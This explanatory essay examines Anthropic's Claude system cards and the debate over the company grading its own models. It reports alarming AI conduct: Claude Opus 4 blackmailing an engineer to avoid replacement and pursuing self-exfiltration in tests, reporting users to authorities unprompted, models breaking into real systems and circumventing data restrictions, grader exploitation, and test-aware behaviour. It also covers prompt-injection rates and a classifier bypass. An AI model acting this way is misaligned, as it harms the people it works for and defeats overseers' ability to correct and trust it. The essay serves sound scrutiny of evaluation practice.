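# Anthropic's case for its detailed Claude system cards, and its critics' reservations

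## What a Claude system card contains: the example of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic is an American company that develops Claude, a family of large language models. These are AI programs that learn from vast amounts of text and can then write, answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer. Alongside each new Claude model, the company publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities, safety tests, known faults and the reasons for releasing it. Some people call this a model card. Anthropic's employees write the cards, and its chief executive and one designated officer decide which safeguards the model needs before release.

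The system card includes unflattering findings about the model. Some readers credit Anthropic with candor for publishing them. Others object that the company is assessing its own product under commercial pressure, and that publishing alarming findings is no substitute for an independent check.

The cards have grown quickly. Simon Willison wrote in *System Card*, a post on his weblog, that the card for Claude Opus 4 was 120 pages long, nearly three times the length of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card published only a few months earlier. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, called the November 2025 card a "150 page book". By June 2026, the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 was 319 pages long, according to Bike4Mind's archive page *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*.

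The newest card, from November 2026, covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Most of its structure dates back to the card for Opus 4. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are forms of one underlying model, and that Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations must apply for Mythos. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) goes through the card part by part, from biological threats and the automation of research to hacking, the model's safety when it acts on a user's behalf, and the model's welfare.

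Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) covers two models released in May 2025, Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. It starts with ordinary misuse, where Opus 4 gave a harmless response to 98.43% of plainly forbidden requests, slightly fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The next section covers attacks in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or an email that the model reads while it works. Opus 4 scored 71% at preventing these attacks without extra defenses, compared with 74% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With the defenses, the scores were 89% and 88%. Other sections cover deception and sabotage, whether the model has interests of its own, and cheating on programming tasks. Willison saw an improvement in the cheating results, as Opus 4 wrote the expected answers straight into its code 67% less often than its predecessor.

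Some of the most awkward passages concern versions that the public never used. Anthropic tests snapshots, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training, and reported that early ones would readily plan terrorist attacks if instructed to. The repairs included restoring a dataset that had been accidentally left out of training. Anthropic withholds some results and thresholds on weapons, and it publishes nothing from the tests of nuclear risk that it runs with the US National Nuclear Security Administration.

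### The decision to apply stricter safeguards

The last and longest part of the card reports tests under the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary set of rules for itself that Anthropic first published in September 2023. In the edition then in force, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have followed.

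The policy paired levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds, with tiers of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The threshold that mattered for Opus 4 concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) defines this threshold as the point at which a model can significantly help people who have a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or use such weapons.

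Every earlier Claude model was released under ASL-2. Anthropic explained that at this tier it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and protects the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 adds separate AI classifiers that scan requests and answers in real time and block a narrow class of weapons-related material. It also adds rewards for outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and security against sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic counted more than 100 security controls.

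Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests for dangerous abilities, ran the evaluations on many snapshots of the model, including some without the usual training to refuse, so that refusals would not hide the model's abilities. The team reported the scores from all the snapshots, and the Alignment Stress Testing team wrote a critique of the report. The report and critique then went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, and the chief executive, and the two of them made the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the board, received the report and oversaw the process. Outside experts contributed tests and advice, but nobody outside Anthropic had a say in the final decision.

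The officer and the chief executive had to decide where Opus 4 stood relative to the weapons threshold, a narrower question than whether it was dangerous. Anthropic distinguishes "rule-out" tests, which can show that a model is clearly below a threshold, from "rule-in" tests, which can show that it has crossed one. Most of the tests in the card are rule-out tests, and rule-in tests are harder to run because they usually need human participants. A model can therefore be too capable to rule out without being shown to have crossed the threshold. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 had passed the weapons threshold, but could not rule out that further testing would show that it had.

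According to Anthropic, its policy required the stricter tier both for a model that had reached a threshold and for one that the company had not yet found to be "sufficiently far below" it. Anthropic called its use of that tier for Claude Opus 4 precautionary and provisional. That fairly describes the evidence, but the policy left the company little room to decide otherwise.

Soon after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic decided to put its next most advanced model under the stronger protections whether or not it had found them necessary. It wanted them running before it was certain they were needed, and it expected to spend some time fixing them. The test results for Opus 4 were therefore only part of the reason the model received these protections. Anthropic also reserved the right to return to ASL-2 if the model turned out to be below the threshold.

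### The bioweapons planning trial

The evidence on weapons that comes closest to a real experiment is a trial in which people with no special guidance tried to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Each group had 8 to 10 members, recruited through two outside firms, and up to two days to work. A control group had only basic internet resources, while other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

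The control group averaged 25% ± 13%, the group with Sonnet 4 averaged 42% ± 11%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63% ± 13%. Anthropic divides the assisted score by the control score to get the uplift, which was 1.70× for Sonnet 4 and 2.53× for Opus 4. It regarded an uplift of up to 2.8× as acceptable and one of 5× or more as a significant additional risk.

The control group scored 25%, so the lower mark, an uplift of 2.8×, corresponds to a score of 70%, and Opus 4 finished seven points short of it. The upper mark, 5×, would require a score of 125%, which is impossible because even a perfect plan yields only 4×. Anthropic gives an alternative for the upper mark, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, which was within reach only if it means a plain score of 80%.

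The error ranges matter more than the scores. If the Opus 4 group's true score were at the bottom of its range and the control group's at the top, the uplift would be 50 divided by 38, or 1.3×, which is less than the 1.53× that Anthropic reports for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the Opus 4 group were at the top and the control group at the bottom, the uplift would be 76 divided by 12, or 6.3×.

That method is crude, since both averages would have to be off by their full margin in opposite directions. Treating the errors as independent and combining them on a logarithmic scale, as one would for a ratio, gives a range of roughly 1.4× to 4.4×. If the ± figures describe how much individual participants differed, rather than the uncertainty in the averages, then the averages for groups of about nine people are about three times more precise, and the range narrows to about 2.1× to 3×. The 2.8× mark falls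 within all of these ranges. Most of the uncertainty comes from the control group, whose error is more than half the size of its score.

The crude calculation also gives a wide range for Sonnet 4's uplift, from 0.8× to 4.4×, so it is hard to say with confidence from this trial alone that one model was below the acceptable limit and the other was not.

Anthropic acknowledges some of the trial's limits. Every participant's plan had at least one critical failure. Writing a plan is a much weaker test than a real attempt, which also takes materials, practical skill and persistence, and the company was unsure how uplift in written plans would translate to the real world. It used a similar threshold anyway, to be conservative.

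### Judgment in both directions

The trial was one of several tests for the ASL-3 threshold. In two others, the models worked through long virology tasks on their own. A score below 0.5 counted as a rule-out and a score above 0.8 as a rule-in, and Anthropic's procedure called for additional evaluation if the score fell in between. Another test compared the models' answers to 33 questions with those of experts.

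| Test | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift in the planning trial | 1.53× | 1.70× | 2.53× | 2.8× acceptable, 5× significant added risk |
| Virology task 1 | – | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.5 rule-out, 0.8 rule-in |
| Virology task 2 | – | 0.635 | 0.720 | 0.5 rule-out, 0.8 rule-in |
| Questions answered better than experts | 18 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 27 of 33 |
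| Safeguards at release | ASL-2 | ASL-2 | ASL-3 | |

Opus 4's result in the planning trial was acceptable on its own, but Anthropic judged the 2.53× figure too close to the limit. It also had other reasons for caution. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists, who questioned the models for three days, saw substantially increased risk in parts of the process, and several outside testers found Opus 4 different in kind from any model they had tried before. On one virology task, Opus 4 scored 0.83, above the rule-in mark. Anthropic wrote that this raised its level of concern, but it did not declare that the threshold had been crossed.

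Anthropic reached the opposite judgment about Sonnet 4, clearing it for ASL-2. Anthropic correctly noted that both of the model's virology scores were below the rule-in mark, but ASL-2 required a model clearly below the threshold, and both scores were above the 0.5 mark for that. The case for clearing Sonnet 4 therefore rested on its lower uplift and on Deloitte's view that its improvements were too small to increase harm. The uplift figure is slightly uncertain, because the trial used an earlier snapshot that was probably less capable than the released model. Anthropic planned more testing and did not expect it to change the outcome.

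In Anthropic's defense, the virology scores count a model's best result in five attempts, which makes it harder for a model to appear safe. Some thresholds were also outdated. On a multiple-choice virology exam, all three models beat the experts' average of 22.1%, which was supposed to count as reaching the threshold, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already done so, and Anthropic concluded that the exam was no longer very informative.

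Still, people who worked for Anthropic had to weigh conflicting results and use their judgment to set the safeguard levels. Their choice for Opus 4 meant that the company used extra computing and wrongly blocked some customers, while their choice for Sonnet 4 avoided both. Readers can see that judgment was involved because the card prints the scores next to the thresholds.

### The blackmail test

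Opus 4 was also the first model for which Anthropic carried out a broad alignment assessment, which tests whether a model deceives, sabotages or pursues aims its developer did not intend. The best-known result came from a staged scenario.

Anthropic had Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails. These implied that the company would soon take the model offline and replace it with a new AI system, and that the engineer responsible was having an extramarital affair. Anthropic also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and sharing Opus 4's values, and more often when they implied that the values differed. Earlier Claude models had also resorted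 to blackmail, though less often.

The test's design largely explains that figure. Given the chance, Opus 4 strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. The testers deliberately removed those options, leaving the model to choose between blackmail and accepting its replacement. The 84% is therefore the rate of blackmail in one contrived dilemma, which is consistent with Anthropic's description of such extreme acts as rare and difficult to elicit overall. It is debatable how much the test reveals about ordinary use, but it does show that the model could resort to blackmail and that the usual training had not removed this behavior.

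Opus 4 also generally carried on with an escape when told in a test that it had already copied itself out of Anthropic's servers without permission. The company noticed late that its ordinary training did little to discourage this, and conceded that the behavior was "still largely present in the final model". To prevent a real escape, it relied on its security and on the model seldom starting one unprompted. In tests where users committed serious wrongdoing and the model was urged to take initiative, Opus 4 frequently locked the users out of computer systems or sent evidence to journalists and the police. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested an early snapshot, found more strategic deception in it than in any model it had studied before.

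Anthropic found this behavior concerning "along many dimensions" but did not believe that it amounted to "a major new risk". It gave three reasons: the bad behavior did not add up to any coherent hidden goal, the model generally preferred to act safely, and it was poor at pursuing harmful aims on its own. The third reason is the least likely to last, since it depends on the model's weakness, and the company acknowledged that a more capable model with more powerful tools might somewhat increase the risk. It also described the assessment as a pilot that made little use of methods for inspecting the model's internals.

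### What became of the safety levels

Anthropic has since dropped much of the ASL vocabulary. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) admitted that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "ASL" only as a name for protections already in place. The company found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future abilities, and it now recommends that developers make a strong argument that their safeguards contain the risk. It presents its own overall argument in a separate Risk Report every three to six months. The 2026 cards sort chemical and biological danger under two new labels. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help someone with a basic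 technical background make known weapons, much like the threshold that Opus 4 might have crossed, and CB-2 concerns the development of new weapons. In its summary of the card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported deploying the model with "ASL-3 protections" and treating it as having CB-1 capabilities, whereas with Opus 4 it had said only that it could not rule out such capabilities.

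## Why Anthropic says it publishes so much, and who credits it

Anthropic promised a card with every new model when its newest model was Claude 2. Its *Model reporting and information sharing* said such disclosures "increase transparency and allow oversight" of how a company develops a model and whether the model suits a given use. Anthropic has since given several reasons that are more specific, and some are more convincing than others.

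### Evidence for lawmakers

In June 2025, about two weeks after the launch of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote a guest essay in The New York Times opposing a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the US Senate was considering. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that he described the blackmail test, along with worrying results from OpenAI's and Google's models. He asked Congress to make the developers of the most capable models post their testing methods, their steps to reduce risk and their criteria for release, so that the public and legislators could follow what the models were able to do and judge whether further action was needed.

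A month later, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) made this a formal proposal. It would cover only the largest developers, and Anthropic suggested cutoffs of around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. Each developer would have to publish a framework for handling severe risks and certify that it was following the framework. When it deployed a model, it would also have to publish a system card summarizing the tests, results and fixes, and update the card whenever it substantially revised the model. Lying about compliance with the framework would be illegal, so existing whistleblower protections would cover employees who exposed the lie.

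Anthropic acknowledged that "views differ on whether and when" AI could pose catastrophic risks, and argued that system cards could help policymakers decide whether more regulation was needed. Someone who thinks the risks are exaggerated can accept that argument, since the cards might prove them right. Anthropic also wanted a law requiring disclosure, because disclosure was voluntary at the time and any company could have stopped it.

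The proposal would ban developers from lying about their compliance with the framework, but a developer could run weak tests, describe them accurately and stay within the law. Anthropic did not propose a safety standard that a model must meet before release. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that by June 2026 Amodei wanted the government to have the legal power to stop dangerous deployments. He wrote that measures such as transparency laws and export controls on chips "are not enough", though they had seemed to be all that was politically possible.

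### The race to the top

Anthropic also hopes to change how its rivals behave. Before the Opus 4 launch, Michael Gerstenhaber, who led product work on Anthropic's AI platform, told the journalist Sharon Goldman that the company wanted to put "pressure on all the labs" to improve safely. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top". If one company publishes a full account of its model's faults, customers and regulators may start to expect the same from the others.

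Scaling policies offer some evidence for this. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the other companies followed Anthropic's within a few months. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) calls the company's overall strategy deeply flawed but grants that it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

The evidence on cards is more mixed. In *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, Goldman (2025) noted that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a card, saying it was not a frontier model. Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model, and an AI governance expert called the card "meager". Anthropic had been setting its example for some time by then. Goldman feared that the backlash against the Opus 4 card would lead other companies to disclose less, although OpenAI had just opened a public page of safety results. In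 2026 OpenAI disclosed a serious security incident of its own, but it is hard to tell how much Anthropic's example influenced that decision, if at all.

### Shared methods and early warnings

Other developers can also reuse what Anthropic publishes. In a 2026 post about failures in simulated deployments, Anthropic wrote that developers and evaluators could use such examples to measure similar failures and build safeguards. Anthropic found the failures with Petri, a model-auditing tool that anyone can download.

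Something like this happened within days of the Opus 4 card's release. In *Claude 4 You*, Mowshowitz collected cases of people getting OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and xAI's Grok-3-mini to report a user's wrongdoing to the authorities, as Opus 4 had. Readers learned that the behavior was not unique to Claude because Anthropic had described the setup.

Publication can also backfire. Willison picked out a passage about an early version of Opus 4 that sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's research. The model had probably been trained on transcripts that the company released with that research. Further training mostly removed the behavior, and Anthropic said it would add machine-readable strings to its published transcripts so that developers could keep them out of future training data.

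In the Times essay, Amodei compared safety tests to wind-tunnel trials for aircraft and said that companies must find the risks "before they find us". This is a better argument for testing than for publishing, since a company could test and fix what it found in private. David Manheim, whom Mowshowitz quotes, gives a reason to publish. He imagines that only one car company publicly counts the people its cars kill or injure. That company would look far more dangerous than its competitors, but it would also have the clearest incentive to bring the number down.

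Events in 2026 severely tested the early-warning argument. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during hacking exercises that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. In September, it published a fuller analysis, admitting that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Earlier cards had described milder forms of the same faults, in which a model explained away inconvenient evidence or pressed on with a task despite possible harm. Readers of those cards would have known about these tendencies, but not how severe they could become.

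Anthropic also withdrew part of its July account, which had suggested that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now thought it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It released the transcript of the worst case "so others can build on our analysis" and promised a regular process for publishing such findings outside the system cards.

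Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) is part of that effort. It describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact, and it left out the organizations' names and some details, partly at their request. System cards are released with their models, so they can't cover what Anthropic discovers months later.

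### Amodei's reply to Nathan Calvin

Amodei has also made an argument about Anthropic's motives. It came out of an October 2026 dispute over a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers and that Politico published. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than a competing bill in Congress and wrote that it made the company's safety-first pitch "ring hollow". Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, was unhappy with Anthropic's response to the criticism and asked what kind of company Anthropic really was.

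*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Calvin's list of nine troubling actions. The list includes deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the end of Anthropic's commitment to stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. It also includes a letter to Congress that attributed Claude's break-ins to the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later walked back the letter.

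Amodei answered with a list of nine items, which he described as "very costly to us commercially while having strong safety benefits". They include the long cards and reports, and the delay of the Mythos models. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic had the models in February but limited them to a small group of cyber-defense partners until June, when stronger safeguards were ready. Amodei thought the delay had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He also cited biological safeguards so strict that competitors use them as a selling point against Claude. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled some of the matters on Calvin's list better, including the letter and the draft bill.

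Mowshowitz reads the reply as a claim about costly signals. An action is a costly signal of someone's motives if a person with different motives would not have thought it worthwhile. The argument would be that the cards take effort and hurt Anthropic's reputation, that a company interested only in profit would not publish them, and that Anthropic therefore probably cares about something else as well.

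Publishing the cards does have drawbacks for Anthropic. Goldman described a wave of hostility on social media after the Opus 4 card, and some people said the results made users distrust both the model and the company. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the White House directed AI companies to secure their systems after the October 2026 report. But that directive also applied to Anthropic's competitors, and lasting commercial damage is hard to find. In September, Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race, had been profitable for two quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Holding back a finished product for four months looks like a much larger sacrifice than publishing a card.

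It is less clear whether a purely commercial company would publish them. The thinner cards from OpenAI and Google in early 2025 suggest that commercial pressure alone favors saying less. But Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic's work on catastrophic risk has also made its models more reliable and controllable, which is what most businesses want. A detailed safety report can help sell such a model.

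How strongly the cards suggest good faith depends on how much more likely a company acting in good faith would be to publish them than a purely commercial one. Suppose, for illustration, that the probabilities are 90% and 30%. Seeing the cards should then triple a reader's odds that Anthropic is acting in good faith. If the commercial company's probability were 60%, the odds would rise by only half. Nobody knows the real figures. The cards are probably some evidence of good faith, but they are far from proof.

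They also don't answer most of Calvin's complaint, which was about what Anthropic builds and lobbies for. A company can be honest about its models' faults and still build those models too fast. Mowshowitz agreed that the items on Amodei's list had been expensive, but he thought other legitimate considerations had compelled Anthropic to act in several cases, in ways not always obvious to the public. If he is right, the expense in those cases is weak evidence of the company's motives.

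### Publicity and lobbying

The main rival explanation is that frightening results are useful to Anthropic. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of fear-mongering to win regulation that suited it. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* charged that Amodei's "doomsday fears conveniently crush his competition". Fortune called his January 2026 essay on AI risk a "novella-length marketing message", though it added that he was not being insincere.

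These critics were attacking Amodei's warnings and policy proposals, so their charge applies only partly to the system cards. The part about lobbying fits fairly well, since Amodei took the blackmail result to the Times within weeks and used it to argue for a law. He did so openly, and Anthropic says it publishes partly to inform lawmakers, so the disagreement is over whom the law would benefit. The July 2025 proposal would have exempted startups, which counts against the idea that it was meant to crush small competitors. But complying would have been easier for Anthropic than for any large rival that was not yet publishing such documents.

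The cards are a strange choice for publicity. A story about a model that schemes to survive may make the model sound powerful, but it is harder to see what Anthropic gains by admitting that it accidentally left a dataset out of training, or that Opus 4, without extra defenses, resisted hidden instructions slightly less well than its predecessor. The cards contain many such admissions, which attract few headlines. A good reputation for safety might help Anthropic recruit researchers who worry about AI, but it would also help a sincere company do so.

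Amodei himself answered that one could suggest an ulterior motive for every decision on his list. He is right, but a determined admirer could also find a noble motive for each of them. Cases where openness would help Anthropic's competitors are more informative.

Training data is one such case. In December 2025, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) published an index that gives AI developers a point for each kind of information they disclose. Its *Anthropic Transparency Report* gave the company three of the 18 points for training data: one for naming its general methods of acquiring data, one for identifying its web crawler and how sites can opt out, and one for telling users how it uses their data. CRFM drew on the Opus 4 card for the first two.

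Anthropic scored zero on the other 15, which include the size of the dataset, its mix of languages and the pay of the workers who help produce it. For 11 of them, it replied that the information was proprietary, usually adding that secrecy protected its competitive advantage. It also said that naming the sources of its licensed data would not necessarily make its development more responsible. That may be true, and the public would learn little about bioweapons from a list of data suppliers. Still, Anthropic has been much more willing to disclose embarrassing information than information its rivals could use.

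### What the reviewers praised

Both Willison and Mowshowitz liked the Opus 4 card because they could learn from it. Willison called Anthropic's cards "always worth a look" and this one "so much fun". He copied out the instructions that had led the model to email regulators about a falsified drug trial, and a short prompt that greatly reduced its cheating on programming tasks. But he called the section on carbon emissions, which had no figures, "weak sauce".

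Mowshowitz called the card a "treasure trove" because Anthropic explained what caused the model's strange behavior and how the company responded. He liked getting the card on release day, and he approved of Anthropic treating a danger found in any version of the model as a danger in all of them. Above all, he praised the decision to apply the stricter safeguards without waiting for proof that the model needed them. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whom Goldman quotes, wanted the information for his work, which involves tracking where the technology is going so that it "doesn't cause major unintended harms".

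None of this was a claim that the model was safe. Willison responded to the 89% score against hidden instructions by saying that in application security "99% is a failing grade". Mowshowitz reported that the research group FAR AI had found a simple way past the new weapons safeguards in only six hours. He also objected that Anthropic had loosened its ASL-3 security rules nine days before they took effect, so that they no longer required protection against employees with access to systems that handle the model's weights. He thought making the change in a public document was "vastly better" than having no document, but he did not think the change was justified.

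Later readers have often been similarly divided. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*, on the September 2026 disclosure, accepted as "a meaningful distinction" Anthropic's point that the models had never strayed from their assigned exercises, but then called it "the whole worry in miniature". Others find the company less frank outside its technical reports. So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, called its communications "slimy" and complained that Amodei changed the subject when Anderson Cooper asked him in an interview whether he earnestly believed AI could kill everyone.

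## The objection that Anthropic grades its own work

A reader can believe that Anthropic publishes its findings in good faith and still have reason to discount them. Anthropic chooses the tests, sets the pass marks, runs most of the tests, interprets the results and earns money if the model ships. Its stake was especially large in 2026 because it had confidentially filed in June to go public, as CFO Dive noted. This arrangement can produce a lenient verdict even if every sentence in the card is true. A team that hopes to release a model can stop looking for problems slightly too early, choose the gentler of two reasonable pass marks, or blame an awkward score on a faulty test.

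A mild preference for shipping can greatly raise a model's chance of release, even if someone who checked each decision separately would probably find nothing wrong. For example, if a release depends on four close calls, and a neutral judge would clear the model on each of them half the time, the model would pass all four about 6% of the time. If the preference raises the chance on each call to 60%, the overall figure rises to 13%, and at 70% it is 24%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the calls as independent, which real judgments are not.

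Anthropic judged Sonnet 4 leniently, but its caution over Opus 4 cost it money. Any bias toward release is therefore at most one of several influences on its decisions.

### Changing the rules

The journalist Garrison Lovely objected on launch day that Anthropic had rewritten the rules it was judging Opus 4 by. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) quotes the company's 2023 promise to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards and said it had ruled out the need for ASL-4, the next tier up, but its policy at the time did not publicly define ASL-4.

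A spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was outdated. An October 2024 revision had turned the levels into tiers of safeguards and no longer required Anthropic to define future tiers in advance. After the article appeared, the company added that its current policy did define the abilities that would require ASL-4. Lovely replied that the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show when a model was close to the threshold. Anthropic was supposed to settle on these before training an ASL-3 model.

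Anthropic's answer deals with part of the charge. To decide that a model does not need the next tier, a company has to know which abilities would trigger that tier, but it does not need a finished list of safeguards. Anthropic had written those abilities down, though only in general terms. It may not even have broken its old promise, since it never determined that Opus 4 had crossed the ASL-3 threshold. But the detailed tests were still missing, and they matter most here because a company that has not committed itself to particular tests can choose them when it already has a model it wants to sell.

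Lovely also disliked how Anthropic announced the change. The company's list of policy versions did not mention the dropped promise, although a marked-up PDF linked from the same page did. Anthropic denied that it could alter its commitments at will, saying that its board must approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Lovely doubted that the Trust was much of a check. TIME had reported that the Trust would appoint three of five directors by November 2024, but in May 2025 Anthropic's website listed only four directors in total. The company had not answered his question about this when he published.

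Anthropic has made larger changes since then. Nathan Calvin's complaints included the end of its commitment to stop on its own and a separate "frontier compliance framework", which he called weaker than the RSP. The framework has no binding rules for models that Anthropic uses only internally. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. Amodei has a point, as nobody in 2023 could have written good rules for the models of 2026. But a company can also use that flexibility to loosen a rule just when it starts to constrain it, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a rule was loosened for that reason.

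### Artificial tests

Anthropic also decides what to test for. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, argues that the company has focused since its first policy on possible catastrophes and too little on harm from current systems, such as ordinary chatbot errors. The cards do cover everyday misuse, but Anthropic set Opus 4's safeguards according to capability thresholds for catastrophic harm. The company does not seem to have responded to her argument.

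Other critics think the alignment tests are too unrealistic to reveal much. The emails in the blackmail test, for instance, were so convenient that the model had good reason to suspect they were staged. A model that treats such a scene as fiction may behave worse than it would in real life, because the plot calls for a threat, or better, because it suspects that someone is watching.

An Anthropic employee replied to this criticism online that the company was not yet claiming to have a safety case (a structured argument that the model is safe) for Claude's alignment. Its policy would require one only when a model got much better at automating AI research. Until then, he suggested, people should read the card as a report of test results. Some critics found this more worrying. If Anthropic had no reliable method for relatively weak models, they saw little reason to expect one in time for much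 stronger models, which the company thought might be only a year or so away.

Anthropic also did more with the results than the reply implies. It concluded in the Opus 4 card that the model's behavior was not a major new risk, and it released the model. By April 2026 its conclusions were stronger. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk". Anthropic argued that its assessment would probably have detected a coherently misaligned model.

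Results in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 make it hard to be confident that the model behaves as well in ordinary use as it does in tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that the model, when asked, could tell tests from real use with 79% accuracy, up from 68% for Opus 4.7. When Anthropic suppressed internal patterns that seemed to represent the model's suspicion that it was being tested, the model deceived and cooperated with misuse moderately more often. Anthropic interpreted this to mean that awareness of tests may make the model slightly more honest and thorough. If so, part of its honesty score comes from the testing itself and may not carry over to ordinary use.

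However, as a check, Anthropic also suppressed patterns that should have been unrelated to tests, and suppressing one of them reduced the model's talk of being tested by about as much. The changes in behavior may therefore have come from disturbing the model in general. That would remove the evidence that test awareness improves the model's conduct, but it would also leave Anthropic without a reliable way to find out whether it does.

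Anthropic also searched for signs that Opus 4.8 was trying to please its grader during training. The model's written reasoning included speculation about satisfying a grader in unintended ways in about 0.1% of training episodes. When Anthropic examined the model's internals, it found signs of exploiting the grader in about 0.5% of sampled episodes. The comparison is rough, since Anthropic considered some of those cases benign, but a reviewer who read only the written reasoning could have missed four out of five cases. Anthropic acknowledged that reading the reasoning may not be enough to detect this behavior.

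### Claude as an examiner of Claude

In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its staff, short of time, had used the model to debug the software that evaluated it. Anthropic itself pointed out that a misaligned model could use such access to influence its own results. Anthropic was not very worried, because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous, coherent goals, and it promised to keep monitoring for the risk.

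This reassurance is partly circular, because a model that had tampered with its tests might also leave no evidence of dangerous goals. Nothing suggests that Opus 4.6 tampered with its tests, and engineers can read the changes a model makes to their code. But even without a scheming model, people in a hurry may have accepted fixes they hadn't fully checked.

Some of the formal tests were no longer much help. On one programming test of AI research ability, Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup with an experimental setup, well above the 300-fold mark that Anthropic associated with about 40 hours of expert work. Anthropic then relied mainly on a survey of 16 people inside the company to judge that the model had not crossed the threshold.

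Anthropic relied on Claude even more in evaluating Opus 4.8. Opus 4.7 summarized the new model's training transcripts so that staff could screen them for bad behavior, and it scored how well the new model followed Anthropic's written account of Claude's intended character. A version of Opus 4.7 without the usual training to refuse was also one of two AI investigators in an audit of about 2,600 sessions. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 come from similar training and probably share some blind spots, so a good rating of one by the other is weaker evidence than a good rating from an unrelated judge.

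Anthropic acknowledged that the scores could reflect the judge's biases. It checked whether the judge gave higher marks to work labeled as Claude's and concluded that such favoritism had little effect. But this check would not reveal mistakes that the judge misses regardless of the label. Two outside groups, the AI Security Institute and Andon Labs, ran their own tests, though on a much smaller scale. Adding unrelated models as judges would be a fairly cheap improvement.

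### Bad news under a reassuring headline

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares the June 2026 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The researchers judged how open each card was and how far an outsider could check it, but did not test the models.

Simula found that Anthropic had disclosed several safety regressions "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". The card included testing by the AI Security Institute, which found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The model and its safeguards had also become worse at blocking hidden instructions, and the model handled self-harm risks less well than before. Simula considered this the clearest case of Anthropic presenting the model as better than the evidence showed.

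Simula's summary doesn't give the rates behind the sevenfold figure, and a rise from 1% to 7% would mean something different from a rise from 10% to 70%. Still, most people will read only the opening summary of such a long card, so a decline in three areas of safety should be mentioned there.

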